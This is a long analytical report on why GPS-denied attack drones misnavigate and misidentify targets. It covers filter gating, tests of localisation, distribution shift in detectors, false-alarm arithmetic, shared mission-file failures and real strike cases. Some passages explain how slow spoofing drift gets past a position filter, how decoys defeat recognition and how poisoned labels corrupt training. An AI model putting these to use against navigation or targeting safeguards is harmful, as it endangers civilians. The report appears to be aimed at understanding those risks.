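Here ν is the difference between the fix and the predicted position, written as a column of two numbers (metres east and metres north), and νᵀ is the same pair written as a row. S is a two-by-two matrix that describes how large this difference normally is. Its diagonal holds the expected variances east and north, and its other two entries show how strongly the east and north errors vary together. Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, is the matrix version of dividing by the variance. d² is the squared distance between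 the fix and the prediction, measured in units of normal error.

If the figures above apply in both directions and the errors in the two directions are uncorrelated, S has 1,000 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so d² is the squared distance in metres divided by 1,000. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the chance that a good fix has a d² above x in two dimensions is e^(−x/2), which equals 1% at x = 9.21. A filter with a limit of 9.21 accepts fixes within about 96 m of the prediction. It rejects a fix 150 m away, which has a d² of 22.5.

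The test is weakest after a long gap without fixes. Suppose the typical inertial error has grown to 500 m and the next fix is wrong by 1 km. Then d² is about 4, well under the limit, so the filter accepts the false fix, gives it almost all the weight and lowers its stated uncertainty to 10 m. When a correct fix arrives shortly afterwards, it is 1 km from the new estimate, so d² is about 5,000 and the filter rejects it. The filter will keep rejecting correct fixes until its uncertainty has grown again or the software restarts the search.

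### Errors that grow slowly

The test compares each fix with a prediction built from earlier fixes, so an error can get through by growing in small steps. Suppose fixes arrive once a second, the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way to each one, and the expected variance of the difference is 125 m² in each direction. If a fault then adds 1 m to the error of each successive fix, the estimate follows about 5 m behind, and d² is 25/125, or 0.2, each time. After ten minutes the position is almost 600 m wrong, and the fault hasn't caused the filter to reject any fixes. A sudden jump of 600 m would have given a d² of 2,880.

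Spoofing can exploit this if the false satellite position starts close to the true one. Accelerometers are a poor defence because they measure changes in speed, and a steady false drift of 1 m/s involves almost no change. Averaging the differences between the satellite fixes and the filter's estimates over several minutes would expose a constant 5 m lag that no single fix reveals. But many filters also estimate velocity, and they soon absorb the false drift into that estimate, so the lag disappears. Matching the ground below to a stored map is a better check on a suspicious satellite position, because a false radio signal can't change the terrain.

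Dhaouadi and colleagues faced a similar problem in their image-matching system, which matches an occasional frame to a stored aerial photograph and follows the matched points through the frames in between. The system measures how far those points stray from where the estimated position would put them. A tight fixed limit on that error made the system rematch repeatedly, while a loose one missed slow drift. They therefore combined a fixed upper limit, which tolerates larger errors just after a match, with a second limit set relative to the error at the last match. The second limit tightens over time, so a gradual rise in error eventually triggers a new match. This catches drift since the last match, but if that match fitted the wrong place well, the low starting error wrongly suggests that the match was correct.

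### Accuracy in recent flights

Terlizzi and Fathian flew a small commercial drone seven times over homes, apartment blocks and business districts around Denver, Colorado, at 97 to 116 m above the ground. They counted a flight as successfully located if the drone's final estimated position was within 100 m of its GPS position. They also compared their method with two older ones.

| Search radius | Area | Flights located | Error when located | Better of the two older methods |
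|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 113 km² | 7 of 7 | 4.7–40.0 m | 1 of 7 |
| 9 km | 254 km² | 7 of 7 | 4.3–38.2 m | 0 of 7 |
| 12 km | 452 km² | 5 of 7 | 7.6–40.7 m | 0 of 7 |

The older methods did much better within a 1 km radius, where they located five and six of the seven flights. All seven flights took place near midday in clear conditions. Even with no failures in seven flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. Within 6 km, the software needed an average of 49 selected frames to settle on the right area, which took up to four minutes. An error of 40 m is small enough to find a refinery but too large to pick out one house in a street, so a drone with a small target would still need a pilot or recognition software at the end.

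The other published results share some of these limits. Dhaouadi and colleagues built their main benchmark from 194 computer-rendered video sequences covering 21 areas of Berlin. This gave them exact reference positions and let them test against aerial photographs from up to 14 years, but rendered video leaves out some of the difficulties of real flight. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) gives success rates and average errors only for the parts of each flight in which the system had not drifted, so those averages leave out the stretches that matter most when an aircraft is jammed.

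These tests were all much shorter or slower than a long-range strike. The Denver flights total less than 15 km, and the real flights in *AeroMap3D*'s benchmark total 134 minutes, about a quarter of one eight-hour mission. The improvement reported in *NGPS* was measured at 4 m/s, roughly a tenth of the speed of a long-range drone. Militaries and manufacturers may well have better unpublished results.

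### The Alaska trial

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tested attack drones under jamming near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. For its Artemis project, DIU was looking for cheap long-range drones that could still find and hit a target with their navigation and radio links disrupted. *Jammed and confused* (2025), a Defense News report from the site, describes the second of the four days. A drone made by AV, formerly AeroVironment, repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Another, made by Dragoon, flew past its target, hit the ground and burned.

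Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to know why AV's drone crashed, because jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways. The drone navigated without satellites, so a bad map or a false position fix is one possible cause. By the end of the trial, both drones were striking closer to their targets.

The same reporter's follow-up, C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), adds that most of the five participating companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, and that immature technology caused some of the failures. Much of the jamming equipment was more than 20 years old, from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had less effect than DIU had hoped. The trial is therefore poor evidence about the limits of navigation without satellites, but it does show that a prototype drone built to fly without GPS can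 still fail badly against old jammers.

### Drones that ended up in other countries

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia's Baltic ports have provided a much larger, unplanned test. The best-documented case is in Finland, where four armed Ukrainian drones crashed in rural areas in March and April 2026 without hurting anyone. In September, Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026) reports that investigators examined the drones, analysed observation data and exchanged information with Ukraine.

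If the drones were relying on airspeed and compass heading after losing satellite signals, an uncorrected 10 m/s crosswind would push them 108 km off course in three hours. This drift is harder to correct over open water, because the sea has no hills or buildings to match against a stored map.

The causes of the other cases are less certain. In August 2025 a farmer found a wreck in southern Estonia. According to LRT's *Suspected Ukrainian drone wreck found in Estonia* (2025), the head of the country's security service said that, on preliminary information, Russia had probably diverted a Ukrainian drone by jamming GPS and by other electronic means. In March 2026 drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours, and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) notes that some of the intended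 targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, a distance over which small navigational errors can become large. In May another drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia.

Ukrainian officials say Russia sends the drones into NATO countries on purpose, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Spoofing could in principle redirect drones this way, but the Finnish investigation blamed jamming, which doesn't steer a drone anywhere in particular. *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, an analysis from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), treats the stray drones as a side effect of Russia defending itself with jamming and spoofing. That explanation fits the public evidence better, although it doesn't rule out deliberate redirection in some cases.

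Estonia has published the most complete count. According to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), Defence Minister Martin Herem said that 39 drones had entered the country that year and six had crashed there, including one that a Romanian fighter shot down. He compared this with thousands of drones sent against targets in nearby parts of Russia, which suggests that at most a percent or two strayed into Estonia. The total share that went astray must be higher, since other drones strayed into neighbouring countries or crashed unseen in Russia, and Estonian radar detects low-flying aircraft only intermittently.

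Herem said possible causes included Russian air defences and a human or technical error in the drone's settings. Such an error would be a fault in the onboard data rather than an effect of jamming. Surviving parts have not been enough to determine the cause. He said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for the drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November before entering Estonia.

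## Recognising targets with data that do not match the battlefield

A drone that reaches the right street still has to find its target in the camera image. Developers train its recognition software on pictures collected weeks or years earlier, often in other places. The less the camera's view resembles those pictures, the worse the software works. If it labels a combine harvester as a tank after jamming has cut the video link, no pilot can see the mistake.

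### From pixels to boxes, classes and scores

A camera frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's colour and brightness. A detector is a neural network that converts this grid into a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "tank" or "car", and a score between 0 and 1. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into wheels, hulls and whole vehicles. The network proposes boxes all over the image, most with scores near zero, and the software drops every box that scores below a chosen threshold. Where several boxes cover the same vehicle, it keeps the one with the highest score.

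Developers train the network on images in which people have drawn the boxes and named the contents. A program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its answers closer to the human ones. To measure how well two boxes agree, developers divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 40 by 20 pixels and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 600 pixels and cover 1,000, which gives 0.6. Many tests count anything above 0.5 as a correct detection.

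It is easy to mistake the score for the probability that the label is right. One common method turns the network's raw outputs into scores with

score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the raw output for class i and the sum runs over all the classes. Raw outputs of 4 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "car" give "tank" a score of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. The formula always divides a total of 1 among the classes on the list, so a combine harvester, which is not on it, can't score low on all three. Many detectors instead score each class separately and can give the harvester low scores throughout, but they do so reliably only if the training pictures included harvesters or something similar.

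Distance makes targets harder to recognise. A camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree view covers about 1,155 m from side to side at a range of 1 km, so a 7 m tank and a 7 m lorry are each about 8 pixels long. At 300 m each is about 26 pixels long, which gives more detail to tell them apart, but the drone has less time to turn away. A zoom lens gives more pixels per vehicle but shows less of the surroundings.

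### Following one object and searching for a class

To lock a target, the pilot marks a patch of the image, and the tracker searches the next frame for the patch most like it, usually near where the last movement would put it. The lock does not depend on the object's class, so it can work on a vehicle that the developers never photographed.

A drone that searches for a class of target has no marked patch to start from, so it compares everything in view with the patterns from its training pictures and attacks something that scores high enough. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that such software compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator does. Some drones combine the two methods. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company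 Swift Beat, has software that can pick out a target, lock on to it and finish the attack with or without a pilot.

A Russian drone apparently running a class search killed three civilians at a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software was choosing the exact target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

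The evidence for this account comes almost entirely from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that officials said they had read terrain images and target types from an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer in the drone that struck. The two wrecks that reporters saw came from other drones. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone on a fixed route would not need an antenna either, so the conclusion depends mostly on the code. Since people chose the station, the weapon's status under the American definition depends on whether the tanks at one station are a "specific target group".

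### Why the battlefield never quite matches the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. In symbols,

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

where x is an image, y is its correct label, and P(x, y) describes how often they occur together. A class may become more common, as when a drone trained on front-line footage flies over a busy road. Or a class may look different because of snow or camouflage nets. The same appearance can also come to mean something else, for example when soldiers start driving the white vans that farmers drive.

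Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that some mismatch between battlefield data and development data is unavoidable in war. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to build and test it. But conflict is harsh and changeable, and opponents deliberately interfere. According to a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to develop the system. Holland Michel concludes that some failures are certain to happen but cannot be predicted in detail, so he calls them "known unknowns". In a UNIDIR statement (2021), he describes the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

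The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because every dataset is finite. Suppose a battlefield has 500 unusual conditions, such as a burning tyre beside a truck, and each occurs in one scene in 1,000. If developers collect 2,000 random scenes, the chance that they miss a given condition is 0.999^2,000, or 13.5%. They will miss about 68 of the 500, and roughly 7% of new scenes will contain something the model has never met. (Ten thousand frames from one video of one tank count as a single scene here, which is why datasets can look much larger than they are.)

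Even if the training data always differ from the battlefield, a detector may handle most unfamiliar scenes well, since a burning tyre doesn't change the shape of a truck. Many failures are also foreseeable. Developers building a drone for Ukraine know that it will meet snow, smoke and nets, and can test for them. Popular Science contrasts an error that testing has revealed, such as a camera that confuses trees with civilians, with one that never came up in testing, such as an infrared sensor that registers a cluster of hot radiators as people. Holland Michel's argument is strongest for the second kind. Soldiers can watch for the first kind while they are connected to the drone, but once jamming cuts the link, they can't notice either.

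### The Air Force test described in 2021

The most quoted example of this problem comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The Air Force first gave an experimental program data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then data from a second sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

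For a drone that has to act alone, reliable confidence scores matter more than accuracy. If detections with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, the software can use a threshold to filter out the doubtful ones. But if only 25% of those detections are right, even a high threshold lets through mostly mistakes.

This is weak evidence, though. Simpson gave approximate figures in a talk, and the article does not say how many images the test used or what counted as accurate. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change lowered the accuracy. Later retellings have also exaggerated the finding. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson had described an experiment with a second sensor. The test is more than five years old, and current detectors may cope much better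 with a new angle.

### Unfamiliar angles, weather and damage

Drones routinely view targets from unusual angles. As a drone dives, its view of a vehicle changes from the side to the roof and bonnet, and a detector trained on shallow views can lose the vehicle in the last few seconds. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Mary "Missy" Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy pilot, describes a similar problem in civilian software, which may recognise motorcycles but not one lying on its side after a crash. She also describes driving software that fails when snow partly covers lane markings or a branch hides part of a road sign. A person fills in the missing part from experience, but the network can use only the lines and shapes that are still visible.

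Damage has a similar effect. A drone may no longer recognise a tank that has lost its turret, but a burnt-out tank with its turret in place may still match the "tank" class so well that one drone after another attacks it.

Maven, the Pentagon's ground-based targeting platform, correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Maven draws on satellite images, radar and far more computing power than a small drone can carry, so a drone at that time would probably have done no better in fog. Maven has had two years to improve since then.

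### Wrong labels, missing look-alikes and misleading backgrounds

Labelling is slow, dull work, and militaries have struggled to organise it. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) cites a survey of US defence personnel in which only 13% of active-duty staff and 32% of civilians said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over a large dataset. Consistent ones do not. Suppose labellers mark every olive-green van as military because the first hundred were. The network will copy the rule. If the same people label the test images, the test will count each civilian green van that the network calls military as a correct answer, and the score will look excellent. (An enemy could also plant wrong labels on purpose, which is a form of data poisoning.)

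Training data also commonly lacks civilian objects that resemble targets. Developers who want to find tanks collect thousands of pictures of them, but may not think to collect pictures of combine harvesters, cattle trucks or cranes. The resulting detector can distinguish tanks from cars very well and still mistake a harvester for a tank. Popular Science describes a sales presentation from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company said his algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

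A network can also learn to recognise the background instead of the object. Suppose 95% of the tanks in a training set stand in fields and 95% of the cars stand on tarmac. A network that looked only at the ground would be right 95% of the time on test pictures from the same collection. In use, it would label a tank on tarmac as a car and a family car crossing a field as a tank. Real networks usually learn a mixture of object and background, so they make fewer of these errors and the problem is harder to spot. Developers can check for it by testing the network on pictures of the same vehicle against different backgrounds.

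### Five military vehicles among 200 civilian ones

Even a detector that works as well in the field as in testing can be wrong about half of what it finds, if targets are rare. The share of detections that are right is

dM / (dM + fC)

where M and C are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, d is the share of military vehicles that the detector finds, and f is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly marks as military.

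On a road with 5 military and 200 civilian vehicles, a detector that finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of the civilian ones as military would average 4.5 correct detections and 4 false ones. Only about 53% of its detections would be correct. If fog and an unfamiliar angle reduced the detection rate to 70% and raised the false alarm rate to 10%, it would average 3.5 correct detections and 20 false ones, so about 15% would be correct.

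| | 90% found, 2% false alarms | 70% found, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: 100 military, 100 civilian | 98% of detections right | 88% right |
| Road: 5 military, 200 civilian | 53% right | 15% right |

A developer who checked the second detector only on a balanced test set would see 88% and might well approve it. For 95% of its detections on this road to be right while it still finds 90% of the military vehicles, the detector could mistake only about 0.12% of civilian vehicles, or one in 845, for military ones.

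A higher threshold can help. If it cut the detection rate to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.2%, 88% of detections would be right, but the drone would miss two of the five targets. This works only if false detections score lower than true ones, which they apparently did not in the Air Force test. Checking many frames of the same vehicle is of limited help, because a system that mistakes a green farm lorry for a military vehicle in one frame will probably do the same in the next fifty.

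The calculation matters most for attacks well behind the front, where civilians still drive. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that since May 2026 Ukraine has stepped up strikes on lorries and fuel tankers on the R-280 highway, which runs through Mariupol, Melitopol and other occupied cities to Crimea. Russian military bloggers say the Hornet-2 drones used there can identify targets independently. There are no public figures for the mix of traffic or the false alarm rate. If a pilot chooses each lorry and the software only follows it, the calculation does not apply, and the risk comes from errors by the pilot and the tracker.

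### Synthetic images

Developers who lack real pictures can generate artificial ones. Deng says this appeals to militaries because they rarely have enough varied, well-labelled images of foreign equipment. A computer that draws a tank already has the correct box and class, so nobody has to label the image, and developers can generate a thousand versions in snow, at dusk or from directly above. This would be an easy way to fill the gap in viewing angles that Simpson described.

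However, most methods of generating synthetic data reproduce the properties of the real data they start from. If no original picture shows a tank under a metal cage, the program will not generate one. Developers can add the cage in a 3D model, but only if they know about it. A network may also pick up on the clean edges and regular textures of computer graphics, which real cameras do not produce. Deng calls synthetic data useful but "not a silver bullet", and says its military use was still mostly experimental in 2023.

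Training on artificial data may since have reached the battlefield. Rzeczpospolita reports that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the New York Times that the system in the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. If he is right, part of the training data was artificial. Propane tanks suit this approach because their shapes are simple and vary little. The crash into the building doesn't show that the training failed, because a drone can recognise a propane tank correctly and still hit a wall on the way to it.

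### Decoys and camouflage

A decoy is a real object that fits the stored description of a target, so it can fool a drone without changing the stored data. Suciu, citing the BBC, reports in *Война муляжей и мистификаций* that decoys make up more than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine. Volunteers build plywood copies of the M777 howitzer that soldiers can assemble in minutes, and some decoy tanks move or give off realistic heat. If half the howitzers in an area are plywood and the detector can't tell them from real ones, no more than about half its detections will be real guns, however well it was trained.

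Some newer decoys seem intended to fool image recognition. In November 2026 UNN reported mannequins in Russian uniforms along roads in occupied territory, some of them on pickup trucks with mock machine guns, but said there was no reliable data on whether they work. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* also mentions Russian vehicles with bold stripes. Two experts, Geert De Cubber in Belgium and Todd Humphreys in Texas, thought unfamiliar patterns could well disrupt recognition, although developers could retrain the systems on them.

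Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones can tell decoys from real targets. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the onboard network compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat. This should expose a cold plywood gun, but it should work less well against a decoy with a heater. It might also mistake a real lorry for a decoy if the engine has cooled overnight. The ministry has good reason to make the enemy doubt that its decoys work, so the claim needs independent test results before anyone relies on it.

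When a drone hits a plywood gun in an empty field, usually only the drone is lost. Old pickup trucks with mock guns are more worrying, because a detector retrained on them, with the trucks labelled as military, may learn to classify any old pickup as military, including those that civilians drive. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a report by the Slovenian outlet 24ur, says that residents of Zaporizhzhia have also started to use disguise, covering gas tanks with slanting plastic sheets to hide their shape from drone cameras.

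### When the lock jumps to something else

A target lock avoids many of these problems because a person has chosen the object, but it can fail when something hides the target. Suppose a marked lorry drives behind a row of trees at 15 m/s and stays out of sight for three seconds. The tracker searches for it 45 m further along the road, but the driver has stopped under the trees. If a van of similar size comes out near the place being searched, the tracker may lock on to the van, because the two vehicles look much alike at 8 pixels long.

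Trackers that update their picture of the target can also drift without a sudden jump. They need these updates because the lorry grows and turns in the image as the drone approaches. But if a branch covers a third of the lorry, the updated picture is one-third branch. After several updates, the tracker may be following the tree with a high match score, because it is comparing the tree with itself. Slow navigation errors get past a position filter in much the same way.

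Comparing the object with the pilot's original mark as well as the latest picture limits this drift. The original mark becomes less useful as the view changes, so designers have to balance the two comparisons. A detector can also check that the tracked object is still a lorry, but not that it is the same lorry.

### What is known about training data in Ukraine

Companies have good reasons to keep their datasets secret, because a list of a model's training data also reveals what is missing from it. The most widely repeated story is about Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Litnarovych wrote in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* that Ukrainian developers had trained recognition software on Soviet-era Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers at a museum in Poltava. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41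 Russian aircraft* quotes a similar claim that military intelligence scanned bombers the year before and trained AI to recognise them and dive on them.

Both articles credit the same source, an outlet called Clash Report, so they amount to one report. That report names military intelligence, whereas Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) attributes the operation to the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU). The two agencies may have shared data. The idea is very plausible, because Russia still flies these types and developers can safely photograph a museum aircraft from every angle.

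It is unclear how much the museum pictures mattered. UNN reported SBU head Vasyl Maliuk as saying that each drone operator had received a specific aircraft as a target, a model of the terrain and a route. By his account, people chose the aircraft, and recognition software would have mattered mainly as a backup when the signal failed.

A bomber on an airfield is also about the easiest target for a detector, because it is more than 40 m long, has a distinctive outline that has hardly changed in decades, and has few civilian aircraft parked beside it. If the software did work there, that would be weak evidence that it could find one military lorry in traffic.

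### Would more combat data solve the problem?

There is a good case that more data, including combat footage, would solve much of this problem. In the earlier example, with 2,000 random training scenes, about 7% of new scenes contained a condition missing from the training data. With 4,000, the figure falls below 1%. Combat footage also shows real mud, nets and wrecks, and developers who see a new stripe pattern can start collecting examples of it the next day. Ukraine has more opportunity to collect such footage than almost any other country.

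A single example rarely teaches a network much. Cummings writes that an algorithm needs tens of thousands of similar images to learn to recognise a tiger, and that each new sensor or set of conditions requires collecting more. She doubts that engineers can fill the gaps one by one, and argues that these systems do not reason from context as people do when they see only part of a sign. Her point about context is weaker now, because large models that handle both images and text use context much better than the systems of 2021. But fitting one into a cheap drone and running it fast enough for a dive is much harder.

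Old data also lose value. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* found that when data must be recent, less is available for training, which caps performance. The study concerned cybersecurity data, but the same reasoning applies to battlefield data. If a unit collects 1,000 useful scenes a month, and each stays representative for three months on average before the enemy changes its equipment or camouflage, the exponential ageing model used for target coordinates predicts that about 2,950 of the 12,000 scenes collected in a year will still match the battlefield at the end of that year. The usable stock then levels off at 3,000. Faster retraining helps the unit use that stock but does not enlarge it.

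Combat footage is also a biased sample. It comes mostly from places where units attack, so it shows many military vehicles and few civilian ones such as school buses. Jamming blocks the video from many of the flights on which the software failed while operating alone, so those failures are missing too. A model trained on this footage may become very good at finding tanks while its false alarm rate on civilian traffic hardly improves. Units could fix part of this by filming ordinary roads, which is cheap and needs no combat.

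Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a 2026 Military Times article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and his company leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

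Self-driving cars have far more data than attack drones and face no enemy, yet they still appear to detect obstacles that aren't there. Cummings (2026) reports that possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle and the driver behind runs into it, are by far the largest category of their crashes. Other vehicles hitting them from behind account for 50% of self-driving crashes, compared with around 30% for human drivers. Some of that difference may come from cautious braking for real obstacles, but if false detections cause much of it, years of collecting data on public roads have not eliminated them. Cars can also respond to a false detection by stopping, an option an attack drone may not have.

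## How a data fault becomes a wrong strike

A well-designed drone runs several checks before it attacks, so a data error has to get past all of them to cause a wrong strike. A single error can do this even if each check is good, because many of the checks rely on the same stored data.

### One shifted map, from route to impact

Suppose planners send a long-range drone to destroy fuel tankers at a military depot. A dairy with its own tankers stands 200 m west of the depot, and a school stands 50 m west of the dairy. Someone made a mistake when converting between mapping systems, so every stored ground image has coordinates 200 m too far east. The target coordinates, the permitted area and the list of no-strike sites came from another source and are correct.

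Jamming blocks satellite navigation, so the drone estimates its position by matching its camera view to the stored images. The images match the ground well, but their shift carries over into the position estimate, so the drone is over the dairy when its software calculates that it has reached the depot. The detector searches within 100 m of that point, which excludes the real depot, and finds a milk tanker. A milk tanker looks much like a fuel tanker from above, and the detector gives it a score of 0.9.

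The software then runs its last checks before the dive.

| Check | What the software calculates | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the planned target | 0 m | 200 m |
| Inside the permitted area | Yes | No |
| Distance to the nearest no-strike site (minimum 150 m) | 250 m | 50 m |
| Latest map fix agrees with the position estimate | Yes | Yes, but both are 200 m out |
| Object is a tanker | Yes | Yes, but a civilian one |

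The attack passes all five checks. The no-strike list has the school's correct coordinates, but the software measures the distance to them from the wrong place, so the list doesn't protect the school. A pilot with working video would probably notice cows and a milking shed where the briefing had described a fence and guard posts, but the video is jammed, so the drone dives without anyone seeing them.

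If the land 200 m west of the depot had been an empty field, the detector would have found nothing to attack. A wrong strike of this kind needs both a wrong position and a look-alike near it. If 1 map in 100 has such a shift and 1 search area in 10 contains a look-alike, multiplying the two gives a wrong strike on 1 flight in 1,000. That estimate is probably too low, because look-alikes tend to cluster around real targets. Depots, lorry parks and dairies all need good roads, and towns grow up around bases.

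The fault can also be in the target coordinates. Suppose a soldier measures a target's position with a handheld satellite receiver, but the receiver restarts and goes back to showing its own location. If he reads out that location, the planner gets precise, recent and valid coordinates, and even a drone with flawless maps will fly to the soldier.

### Why three checks can be little better than one

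Two checks are independent if a failure of one tells you nothing about whether the other will fail. The chance that checks A and B both miss an error is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the chance that B misses the error given that A has already missed it. A designer can multiply the two failure rates only if P(B | A) is the same as P(B).

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of wrong targets in testing, and all three use the drone's position estimate. Suppose also that in 8% of wrong-target cases the estimate is wrong in a way that defeats all three, and that their other misses have separate causes. A wrong target then gets past all three checks slightly more than 8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent. The second and third checks have reduced the misses only from 10% to about 8%, and adding more checks that the same position errors defeat would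 not reduce them below 8%.

A check based on other evidence reduces misses much more. If it also misses 10% of wrong targets, but independently of the position, the combined misses fall from 8% to 0.8%. It is hard to tell whether the evidence is separate, because two maps from different suppliers may come from the same satellite survey, and two intelligence reports may rely on the same informant.

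### Twenty aircraft with one mission file

Sharing data matters even more when many aircraft fly together, because it can lead to a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes many units fail at once. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 5% chance of attacking the wrong place. The average is one wrong strike per raid, whether the errors are independent or all come from one shared file. But a shared file makes it much more likely that many drones will attack the wrong place in the same raid.

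| Wrong strikes in a raid of 20 | Independent faults | One shared file decides all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 95% |
| 1 to 3 | 63% | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | 1.6% | 0 |
| 10 or more | About 1 in 90 million | 5% |

For independent faults, the chance of exactly k wrong strikes is

C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k aircraft from 20. For k = 10 this is 184,756 × 0.05^10 × 0.95^10, or about 1 in 93 million, and adding the chances for 11 to 20 brings it to roughly 1 in 90 million. With a shared file there are only two outcomes. Either the file is right and nobody errs, or it is wrong and all 20 do.

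Real raids lie in between, since each aircraft can also have individual faults, such as a knocked sensor. But even a small chance of a shared fault accounts for most of the risk of many wrong strikes in one raid. If the shared file is wrong in 1% of raids and individual faults account for the rest of the 5%, the chance of ten or more wrong strikes is about 1%. That is nearly 900,000 times the figure for independent faults.

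A unit may also take a long time to notice the problem. With a fully shared file, the unit has about an even chance of flying 13 raids in a row (260 flights) without a wrong strike. If the faults were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 600,000. From such a record, commanders could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the error rate is far below 5%.

Splitting the 20 aircraft evenly between two independently prepared files reduces the chance that all 20 go wrong from 5% to 0.25%. But it raises the chance that at least ten go wrong from 5% to 9.75%, because a fault in either file is enough. Launching one aircraft first and watching where it strikes could expose a bad file before the others leave.

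### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The best-known strike on a wrongly identified building happened during the Kosovo war, when an American bomber crew hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. It involved no drone or jamming. According to The New York Times (2026), the CIA had used old maps and poor methods and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but had suffered because his staff was stretched too thin.

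The crew could have received a correction in flight if anyone had known the target was wrong. But the planners had taken their information from the CIA, so they would have confirmed the same wrong target if asked. A camera might not have helped much either, since an embassy and an arms agency's headquarters can both look like office blocks. Contact with someone who knew the neighbourhood would have been more useful.

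### The school in Minab, February 2026

Outdated data also appear to have caused a far deadlier strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

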